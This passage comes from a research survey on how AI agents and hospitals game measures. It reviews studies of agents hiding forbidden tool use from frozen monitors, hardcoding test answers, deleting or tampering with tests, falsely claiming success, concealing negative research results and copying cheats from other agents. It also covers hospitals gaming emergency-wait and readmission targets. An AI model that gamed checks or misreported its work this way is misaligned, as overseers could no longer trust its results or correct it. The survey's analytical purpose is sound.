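Monitors that did not keep learning did worse and sometimes made concealment more common. When the researchers froze their own monitor, the smaller Qwen model still used the lookup in 97.3% of runs and failed to disclose it in 48.5%, up from 7.4% without any monitor. Concealment now gave the model an advantage, probably because a frozen monitor caught open use more easily than hidden use. Across three models and two kinds of fixed monitor, undisclosed use rose in three of the six combinations. Another method, which trains the agent to judge its own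 reasoning, also ended use of the lookup, but those agents answered at most 27% of questions correctly.

The remedy depends heavily on the verifier. When Li and colleagues removed the rule that quotations must appear in the record, the verifier upheld about half of the false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool in 99.9% of runs. They prove that honesty is the best strategy if the verifier's largest error is less than half the points for a correct accusation and the penalties are high enough. For their full design, they report errors of 18% to 49% of those points. But these figures are twice an average error rate, while the proof concerns the worst case, so the proof does not strictly apply to the experiments.

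### Skipping tests and cheating on them

Developers usually judge coding agents by automated tests. An agent can keep code from being tested by skipping or disabling a test, or by putting the code where no test reaches it. Such diversion lowers coverage. An agent can also run every test but pass dishonestly, for example by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Coverage then stays complete, but the score no longer measures whether the code works. Most published rates are for dishonest passing.

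In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read, change or delete. They also kept some tests hidden, used language models to look for cheating, and reviewed the suspicious cases themselves. The results below are for three commercial agents on the 145 problems with clear requirements.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
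|---|---|---|---|
| Stored expected answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Wrote a partial solution that suits the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Gemini deleted the test files after its solutions had passed, and the solutions were correct. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to tidy up its own test files, though this is the behavior that looks most like avoiding a test. The partial solutions are also ambiguous, because a programmer who can't solve the whole problem might honestly submit one.

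On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex stored expected answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. For some of these problems, storing the answers was almost the only way to pass, so the high rates are partly due to the faulty tests.

*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong and colleagues, deliberately gives agents tasks that no honest solution can pass. Any pass therefore shows that the agent cheated, and researchers don't have to judge its motives. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) cite the benchmark as evidence that agents exploit test cases when the task is impossible. Because agents in the benchmark can only fail or cheat, the result doesn't measure how often they cheat in ordinary work. A pass also doesn't show whether the agent skipped a test or satisfied it dishonestly.

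Gabor and colleagues also tested later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using the same setup for every model. They found no clear overall trend in cheating over time, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that cheating may have moved to harder tasks that their test does not include.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers larger programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a simple file reader to an operating system. The agent can see one set of tests, which checks features separately, but not a second set, which checks the same features in combination. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program length.

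Some of this was plainly gaming, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between visible and hidden test scores as gaming because the hidden tests add no new requirements, but an honest agent can also build features that fail when combined. Suppose each feature works 97% of the time, failures are independent, and each visible test uses one feature while each hidden test uses five. An honest agent would pass 97% of the visible tests but only 86% of the hidden ones, a gap of 11 points. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could also reflect a lack of ability. None of these gaps measure skipping, since every test runs.

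*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes behavior closer to skipping tests. The team reviewed training runs in which one of its models repaired software, and found that the model tampered with tests in 3.7% of runs and with the evaluation software in 8.3%. Disabling a test would count as tampering, but these rates don't show whether or how often the model did that.

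The model succeeded in 60% of runs overall, but in only 47% of runs where it tampered with tests and 41% of runs where it tampered with the evaluation software. It may have resorted to tampering when it was already stuck. It succeeded in 72% of runs where it retrieved an existing solution. If these differences are causal, rewarding passed tests would encourage the model to look up solutions and discourage it from tampering.

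The Qwen team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored how the model reached its solutions. On three versions of the SWE-bench programming test, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of all tasks, the total success rate fell from 69% to 61%, which on its own would suggest that the safeguards made the model worse.

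### Claims of success after failed runs

If people check only the work that an agent reports as unfinished or doubtful, they miss any failure that it reports as a success. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, one agent claimed completion in 64 of its 71 failures (90%). A weaker agent often ran out of steps before claiming completion. A more capable agent may therefore make more false claims because it gets to the end more often.

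Many of these agents probably didn't know that they had failed. *Experience Rot* (2026) examined agents that relied on outdated experience of how a tool worked. A keyword search found that 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a report that the task was done. In one part of the experiment, 184 runs used the old method without reading back the result, and 183 of them failed. Another 97 runs used the old method but did read back the result, and 94 of those succeeded.

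The task can also mislead the agent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. In one task, the site sent a forged message that a product return had succeeded, and the agent declared the job finished without checking the order. An agent that believes such a message is careless, but it isn't hiding anything. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion at the end of at least 99% of the altered runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

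When a very small model runs as an agent, a normal ending is weak evidence that it did the task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared software for running such models as agents. In 127 runs, the agent produced none of the required files, yet 85 of those runs ended normally. A company that treated a normal ending as success would have accepted all 85. The models had at most 4.7 billion parameters, so the obvious explanation is lack of ability.

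Knowing what an agent had seen before it made a claim helps to separate mistakes from concealment. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses the label "false success claim" only when the agent had seen some evidence that its work was correct, such as a passing test of its own. Such a claim is an honest error, or at least an understandable one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent the finished code to the wrong place. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

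Leaving out part of the work is harder to excuse, because the agent can usually tell from its own record what it left out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one file unopened. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one line of it. When agents delegated the review to other agents and the result was incomplete, they did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. However, an agent that delegates may not know what its helpers left out. The unread files are kept away from later checks, and a reader of the agent's report would assume it covered every file.

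The study suggests that training may reward models for appearing to complete a task, but it did not test this. It notes that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. That is a developer's explanation for one model, and a controlled experiment would be stronger evidence.

### Negative results in research reports

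Research agents have more freedom to choose what they report because many research questions have no automatic test. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks based on published papers. Another AI agent then checked the code, data, logs and report from each of the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

Overstated claims with concealed negative results appeared in 78.1% of runs. In 82.5% of runs, the research agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work but still reported the conclusion unchanged. In one run, a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the network had barely learned anything. The agent called this finding "uninterpretable" in its self-review, yet opened the abstract with it. The full report included the warning, so the agent had made the problem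 easy to miss but had not fully concealed it.

These percentages depend on the AI judge, which agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But Fei and colleagues don't report agreement separately for concealed negative results, so the 78.1% could be noticeably too high or too low.

Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents not having learned to act on their own criticism. The agents could find the flaws, but nothing required them to change the report. Earlier training may have taught them to prefer impressive conclusions, but the study can't show this because it did not vary any reward. The AI judge found only one borderline case of an agent gaming its own review score. Agents trying to look good at every stage would probably have written more favorable reviews.

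One case did involve code that the check never reached. An agent had to search for the best error-correction design for quantum computers. Its program contained a real search, but under the grader's settings it wrote out a stored answer instead. The agent disclosed this in the program's documentation. The answer may have come from an earlier search, but the score no longer showed whether the program's search worked.

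*InnovationEval*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found a clearer case of selective reporting. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection that the task did not allow. Part of a lead gained this way is luck, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. The agents' records showed that they were aware of the practice, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Selection gave them better scores, but without a comparison in which it brought no advantage, it remains uncertain how much that incentive influenced them.

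Other errors look more like poor record-keeping. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers from a test in which nine agents worked on 15 open research problems. Only 21 passed an integrity review by a language model. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Comparing the wrong numbers with the right ones would help to distinguish careless copying from selective reporting, because careless copying should produce errors in both directions, while selective reporting should mostly produce errors that make the results look better.

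Agents sometimes report negative results openly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents proposed hypotheses, found evidence against them and presented the negative results as their main findings. They also reviewed their own papers across dozens of rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance, although they could have written more favourable reviews.

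The original authors rejected both papers, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, so their negative results were weak. They responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, and they left more than half of their credits unspent. This looks like poor judgement about what good research requires. Two papers can't establish how often agents report negative results openly, but they do show that agents don't always hide them. Fei and colleagues also tested the main model, Claude Opus 4.8, and concealed negative results were among its ten most frequent failures in their study.

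## Experiments with chains of AI agents

When AI agents work in a chain, each one often receives only what the previous one wrote. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), for example, one agent reports on a text, another assesses the report, and a third classifies the text from the assessment alone. If the report omits a detail, the third agent can't take it into account, however capable it is. Coverage is 100% because every item reaches the last stage, but a check there can examine only what the earlier agents passed on.

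A detail can go missing by accident or because an agent gains from leaving it out. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that an agent often has information that the agent directing it does not see, and may not pass it on. The omission looks the same to the directing agent in either case, so researchers again need to test whether it changes when they change how the agent is scored.

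### How false figures become harder to find

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies accidental loss of information in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns the results into prose, and the Reviewer checks that the report is consistent with itself. Only the Researcher sees the filings. In one illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the Reviewer approves the reasoning, though no agent gains anything from the error.

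The experimenters planted 346 false figures in the Researcher agent's output, typically by changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. They then searched each agent's output with a language model, which looked for suspicious claims without access to sources, and a simple program, which compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Output searched | Found by the model | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
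| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came when the Analyst turned the figures into calculations. By the end, 23.7% of the false figures escaped both methods.

In another experiment, with a chain built on a different model, a program checked the numbers after each of the first three agents and passed corrections on. Singh and Pawar report that the chance of an error escaping rose from 24.6% at the first check to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. These rates overstate the decline in detection because they are shares of all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. The last column below counts only errors still in the text, assuming that the program flagged nothing else.

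| Check after | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged, as a share of all 346 | Reported escape rate | Escape rate among errors still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 57% |

Later checks still did worse by this measure, though the first two were nearly equal. The checks also tended to miss the same errors. The first check missed about 85 errors, and the other two caught only about five of them.

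Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check only at the end and 16.2% with checks at all three handoffs. Singh and Pawar attribute the end check's poor result to information lost along the chain, but the check also had no way to lower survival, because no agent came after it to correct the errors it flagged. The 2.3-point difference is therefore probably chance. In the earlier experiment, the program still found two-thirds of the errors in the final text, so an end check that could send a report back might do much better, but Singh and Pawar didn't test one.

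The handoff checks raised the share of reports without planted errors to 68.6%, from 20.0% with only an end check. Yet the average quality score fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, so a company that chose its design by this score would remove the checks. The evaluator judged only internal consistency, and in about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the false number without supplying the correct one.

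Later agents can repair more errors if they receive the original task along with the earlier work. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had three agents answer multiple-choice questions in turn, each seeing the question and the earlier work. A more structured handoff raised accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in five. With three copies of one Claude model, accuracy rose from 61% to 98% on programming questions but stayed at about 80% on logic questions. The models are now old, and a short question is much easier to pass along than a set of company filings.

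### Fixed contracts at handoffs

A developer can also specify in advance what every handoff must satisfy. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial system that compares each handoff with a contract listing requirements such as required fields, approved discounts and payout limits. The system makes this comparison with ordinary code, so the same handoff always gets the same result. In a simulated insurance claim, the agents arrived at a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810, and the system stopped the claim before payment.

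Elina tested the system in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, all using the same language model. The first version of the paper reported better results in every workflow. A later audit found that the scoring software for three of them had given full marks whenever the system stopped a run early, whether or not anything was wrong. Elina then reviewed all 94 stops by hand and found that 58 had caught a real defect, one was a justified escalation, and 35 were false alarms.

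The measured benefit in the hospital workflow depended almost entirely on how the scoring treated unjustified stops:

| Treatment of unjustified stops | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Counted as successes | +12.4% |
| Left out, which keeps 9 of 25 pairs of runs | +11.1% |
| Counted as failed work | −60.8% |

When unjustified stops counted as failures, the system made results worse in four of the six workflows. Elina has since corrected the faults that caused the false alarms and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet repeated the live trials.

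Even a correctly configured contract can't catch a false statement that breaks none of its rules. It can verify that a payout matches the policy, but not that the medical report supporting the claim is true. It also offers little protection where nobody can specify the right result in advance, as in open-ended research.

Omissions are particularly hard to detect because even when a contract requires an agent to fill in a field, an empty answer may be correct. Eight of the false alarms occurred because the system treated legitimate answers, such as a patient having no known allergies, as missing information. A rule that accepts "none" removes these alarms but also accepts "none" from an agent that has left something out.

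### Escalation as a gate

An agent that can refer cases to a person acts as a gate, because the person sees only the cases it escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when it should do so. Let H be the cost of a person's time and E the larger cost of acting on a wrong answer. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average and escalating costs H. The agent should therefore escalate when

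p < 1 − H/E.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. The rule assumes that the person always decides correctly.

The researchers tested eight language models on predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, and people's film preferences and ratings of toxic comments. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, asked for a prediction, and then asked whether to act on it or escalate. They used the answers to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its cases.

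This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that, according to the fitted line, they would escalate most cases even when they were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. No threshold was wrong in itself, since the researchers had not yet told the models what errors and reviews cost. But a company that replaced one model with another could greatly change how many cases people see without changing the instructions.

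The researchers then set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for a review and measured how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training the Qwen model on worked calculations was more effective still. It then chose correctly in almost every case, including for film preferences, which were not in its training data. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure for the calculation. Without that figure, the model made one up and, at the same cost ratio, chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule but not to judge its own reliability. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes estimating that reliability from the model's output as it writes,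 so that it can hand a task to a stronger model before finishing a bad answer.

A stage that estimates its own reliability accurately can still escalate too few cases if its score leaves out later errors. Suppose a review costs €10 and an error costs €100, so the stage should escalate any case where its chance of being right is below 90%. Of 1,000 cases, the stage has a 98% chance of being right on 600 routine ones, 85% on 300 unclear ones and 60% on 100 hard ones. The company deducts €10 from the stage's score for each escalation and nothing for errors.

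| Cases escalated | Errors | Total cost to the company | Charge to the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 unclear and hard | 12 | €5,200 | €4,000 |
| 100 hard | 57 | €6,700 | €1,000 |
| None | 97 | €9,700 | €0 |

The stage does best by settling every case itself, which costs the company €4,500 more than the right policy. If nobody checks the settled cases, the accounts show the saving on reviews but not the 85 extra errors. A customer-service bot has a similar incentive if its score is the share of enquiries it settles without involving staff.

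Penalizing the stage for part of the damage may not be enough. If the penalty for each error is a share s of the damage E, the stage's threshold becomes 1 − H/(s × E). When s is one-fifth, the threshold is 50% and the stage still settles every case. When s is one-half, the threshold is 80% and the stage escalates only the hard cases. The share must exceed two-thirds before the stage also escalates the unclear cases.

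### The missing training experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an upstream agent on a local score while letting it decide which items a later check receives. Such an experiment could test whether a language model would learn the policy that the score rewards.

*MarsRL* (2025) comes close to the situation in the example. It trains agents that solve problems, verifiers that look for mistakes, and correctors that fix them. The correctors receive only solutions that a verifier has flagged, so the verifiers control the routing, and each has its own reward. But training compares every verdict with the known answer, and a verifier loses points if it passes a wrong solution, so it gains nothing by keeping bad work from the correctors. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a model to choose which other models to consult, but rewards it for the final answer as well as for low cost. Later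 errors therefore lower this router's reward, whereas they don't affect the score of the stage in the example.

*EAIR* (2026) gives agents a local incentive and a way around a check, but does not train them. It simulates a company in which six agents have their own performance targets. Agents can approve customer payments under a limit on their own, but larger ones go to a finance agent. Two of the five roles that can make payments have a target for customer satisfaction, which rises with the amount paid. Prompts, a dashboard and managers' warnings add pressure to meet the targets. This design can test how existing models respond to pressure, but not whether training with a reward would teach them to keep payments under the limit.

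A direct test would be to train two copies of one gate, scoring one only on the items it forwards and the other on all items, and then examine all the items each held back. Accidental losses should be similar in both. If the copy scored only on forwarded items held back more of the defective items, the scoring method would be the likely cause.

### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how an unreliable check can affect agents other than the one it scores. Both are about cheating on code tests, not about keeping items away from later checks.

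Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where correct code fails because one test is wrong. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report tasks they could not complete. In many experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label saying whether the tests had accepted it. These results come from separate experiments with the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

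| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 | 34% |

The label mattered even when the code was identical, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. But many also copied rejected cheats, so the record probably also helped them cheat by showing them a working method. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

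Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid controlled only the planted agents, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments with labels. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

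Warnings from honest agents helped most before the tests had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the tests had accepted.

In the other study, the first models to cheat learned to do so in training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave small models documents about weaknesses in a code test and then rewarded them for passing it. They paired two of the resulting cheaters with 14 models that had not had this training. Before each of the 14 wrote a program, it was shown three, five or ten passing programs that a cheater had written for other tasks. The researchers counted a program as cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one.

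Given ten examples from the more influential cheater, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Eight of the 14 models stayed below 4%. But low rates on a first attempt could be misleading. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again with the test's error messages, it cheated 24.9% of the time.

The two studies rank developers' models differently. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. The studies used different model versions and different tasks. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and no honest way to pass, whereas the agents in the coding study had no such rule and could pass honestly. Neither ranking is a reliable guide to how a model will behave in another chain.

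Hu and colleagues also derive when cheating grows from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the previous one. Let θ be the chance that it produces a successful cheat when exactly one of the k is a cheat, and u the chance that it passes when none is. A small share of cheats grows if

R = k × θ / u

is above 1, and shrinks if R is below 1. With k = 5, θ = 10% and u = 40%, R is 1.25. If the agents can pass honestly 80% of the time, R falls to 0.63, because honest programs crowd out the cheats. The formula treats θ as fixed, but in one chain on hard tasks the cheats acquired more persuasive justifications as they passed from agent to agent.

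Cheating also brought a coder more work, even though the coder did not control how tasks were assigned. In one experiment, models assigned tasks among four coders, using records of how often each had passed the weak test. Several of these models chose the cheater more often than an honest version of the same coder because cheating had inflated its score.

A reviewer between agents can reduce the spread of cheats. If it lets through 10% of cheats and 80% of other passing programs, R falls to an eighth, from 1.25 to 0.16. In the experiments, reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that a program had passed the weak test. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

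## Hospital targets in routine data: emergency waits, readmissions and waiting lists

Governments score hospitals on how long patients wait and how often they are readmitted, and the hospitals record most of the data for these scores. Governments did not assign the targets at random, so a change in the figures may come from the target, from better care or from another policy that began at about the same time.

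### Emergency waits

In the early 2000s England set its hospitals a four-hour limit for dealing with emergency patients. Ratings and money depended on the results, and senior managers suffered if their hospital did badly. According to a summary by Tenbensel and colleagues, some hospitals kept arriving patients in ambulances so that the clock started later, and independent audits found false entries for arrivals and departures. Locker and Mason found that the recorded stays of patients admitted to a ward bunched around the limit. They also identified short-stay units, where patients remain under observation without joining an ordinary ward, as a key way hospitals managed the target.

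New Zealand's six-hour target of 2009 relied on published results and informal pressure from the health minister. Tenbensel and colleagues studied four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They used the hospitals' records from 2007 to 2012 to compare three indicators of gaming before and after the target.

One indicator is rounding. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have a time of exactly six hours. At Hospital 2 this share peaked at 24% in 2011. If the other nine minutes show the normal pattern, about 16 of every 100 patients in this range had a false time of exactly six hours. The timing suggests that the target, and not just a habit of rounding, caused the excess. It appeared after 2009 at three hospitals and earlier at Hospital 2, which had introduced its own six-hour limit in 2008.

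Another indicator measures the spike at the limit among patients admitted to a ward. If a% of them have a recorded stay of 346 to 360 minutes, b% a stay in the 15 minutes before that and c% a stay in the 15 minutes after, the height of the spike is

a − (b + c)/2.

With shares of 9%, 4% and 2%, the height is 6 percentage points. In 2009 only Hospital 2 had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 all four hospitals had one.

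The remaining indicator is the share of patients with a recorded stay of 15 minutes or less. It picks up the family doctors' referrals that Hospital 4 counted as emergency visits.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients within six hours, April to June 2009 | 80.7% | 78.7% | 62.6% | 55.5% |
| Patients within six hours, October to December 2012 | 94.9% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 97.8% |
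| Rounding to six hours, 2011–2012 | Very high | Moderate | Moderate | Very high |
| Spike at the limit, 2012 | Over 8 points | About 4 points | About 4 points | About 4 points |
| Very short stays, 2012 | No spike | No spike | No spike | 24% of patients |
| Spending on the target per emergency visit | $6.44 | $15.14 | $17.42 | $32.32 |

Tenbensel and colleagues write that the very short stays made the target significantly easier for Hospital 4, but the effect on its score was small. With 24% of patients counted as automatic successes, the hospital needed to deal with 93.4% of its other patients in time instead of 95%. Without the very short stays, its result at the end of 2012 would have been about 97.1% instead of 97.8%, which still meets the target. The hospital's other methods of stopping the clock may have mattered more, but the records don't show how much they changed the score.

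Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed the most, although they had little else in common. Hospital 1 was the smallest and spent the least, and its chief executive put direct pressure on emergency staff. Staff had few spare beds, so they moved patients into ward corridors and a small assessment unit. From 2011, a surgical patient who arrived at 10 pm would wait in the emergency department until nearly 4 am and then move to the assessment unit, because no surgical registrar worked overnight. The move stopped the clock, but the patient still had to wait for a surgeon. At Hospital 4, gaming was part of a well-funded plan. The hospital spent the most, had the support of managers across the hospital, and opened a larger emergency department with a short-stay unit in 2011.

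Hospital 3 had the worst official result of the four hospitals and comparatively little gaming. Managers put less pressure on its staff, and some clinicians objected to taking patients off the board before the patients had left. Tenbensel and colleagues mention Julian Le Grand's distinction between "knights", who act from intrinsic motives, and "knaves", who respond to external rewards. They think the character of frontline staff could have affected the amount of gaming only at this hospital.

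Other research found that the target also had clear benefits for patients, probably because they moved through the hospitals more smoothly. These benefits appeared within the first 18 months, and gaming intensified afterwards. Hospitals also gamed more as they came closer to 95%. One reason may be that they made the easy improvements first, and the remaining delays came from a shortage of ward beds, which an emergency department can't fix. Another may be that the new short-stay units gave staff somewhere to put patients who were about to exceed the limit. At Hospitals 3 and 4, gaming rose after these units opened in 2011. Hospital 1 gamed heavily without one, so the units can't be the whole explanation.

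### Readmissions that drop out of the measure

Since October 2012 Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, has cut its payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, and it first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A return counts only if the hospital bills both stays as inpatient admissions. If a doctor places the patient "under observation" for either stay, Medicare treats that stay as outpatient care and doesn't count the return. Patients under observation are often in the same wards as inpatients and see the same staff. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (Sheehy, Locke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the measure misses nearly one in five returns for the targeted conditions because of observation stays.

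Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, added the missing observation stays back into the count. They examined 8.9 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2015 and compared the targeted conditions with others that Medicare did not penalise. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of patients who returned within 30 days, from before the law to after penalties began.

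| Stays counted | Targeted conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only, as in the official measure | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays also counted as returns | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Observation stays counted as returns and as first stays | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

By the official measure, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points, from 22.14% to 20.65%. That was 0.35 points more than the fall for other conditions, or roughly 40,000 hospital stays a year, which looks like an effect of the programme. With all observation stays included, the fall for the targeted conditions is only 0.66 points, and the difference from other conditions is too small to distinguish from zero.

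In the middle row, counting observation stays as returns halves the fall in returns for the targeted conditions but hardly changes the difference between the two groups. So returning patients were moving into observation whether or not their condition carried a penalty. The programme's apparent effect disappears only when first stays under observation are counted too.

For the other conditions, the share of stays under observation rose from 14.1% to 21.3%. Before the law, 13.8% of observation patients returned, compared with 19.4% of inpatients, so a larger share of observation patients lowers the average. This shift alone accounts for about 0.4 points of the 0.76-point fall in the last row. If hospitals would previously have admitted the additional observation patients as inpatients, only the label changed, and the combined rate gives the right comparison. But if hospitals would have sent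 them home, they dilute the average, and the programme may have had a small effect after all.

Sabbatini and colleagues believe that relabelling explains much of the change. To support this, they repeated the comparison using only untargeted conditions in which observation made up less than 10% of stays. Dilution should matter much less there, yet the results were almost the same. They also compared hospitals in the programme with exempt ones, such as small rural hospitals and those in Maryland. Readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by about half a point more at the exempt hospitals, whether or not observation stays were counted. Exempt hospitals differ from the rest in many ways, but this comparison provides no evidence that the penalties worked.

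Relabelling alone doesn't prove that hospitals were trying to avoid the penalties. Six of the seven researchers tested that idea in a second study, *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023). If hospitals used observation to avoid penalties, it should have grown faster for the conditions that carried them. The share of stays under observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for the first three targeted conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for comparable untargeted ones. After penalties began, the monthly increase was only 0.02 percentage points larger for the targeted conditions. Chronic lung disease, which Medicare added to the programme later, showed no significant difference.

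Wright and colleagues think that payment audits are a better explanation. In 2009 Medicare extended nationwide a programme in which contractors look for overpayments. The contractors concentrated on short inpatient stays that they thought hospitals should have billed as observation. The audits applied to every condition, which fits the similar growth in both groups. Contractors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in the 2013 financial year, whereas readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022. A later rule also discouraged inpatient admission for most stays that would cross fewer than two midnights, but Wright and colleagues found no clear change in the trend when it took effect in October 2013.

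Using observation to avoid penalties would also have been expensive. It can reduce the payment for a stay by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64% of a hospital's Medicare revenue from patients. These figures suggest that a general policy of relabelling would have lost money, though they don't show what one more readmission would have cost a hospital close to a penalty.

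One weakness of the comparison between conditions is that a hospital worried about penalties might have put more patients of every kind under observation, because one rule for the whole hospital is simpler than a separate rule for three conditions. Wright and colleagues reply that readmissions fell noticeably less for the untargeted conditions, which suggests that hospitals concentrated on the targeted ones. But in the earlier study, the official rates for the two groups fell by 1.13 and 1.48 points, so the difference is not large. The audits remain the more convincing explanation because they gave hospitals a direct reason to relabel stays of every kind.

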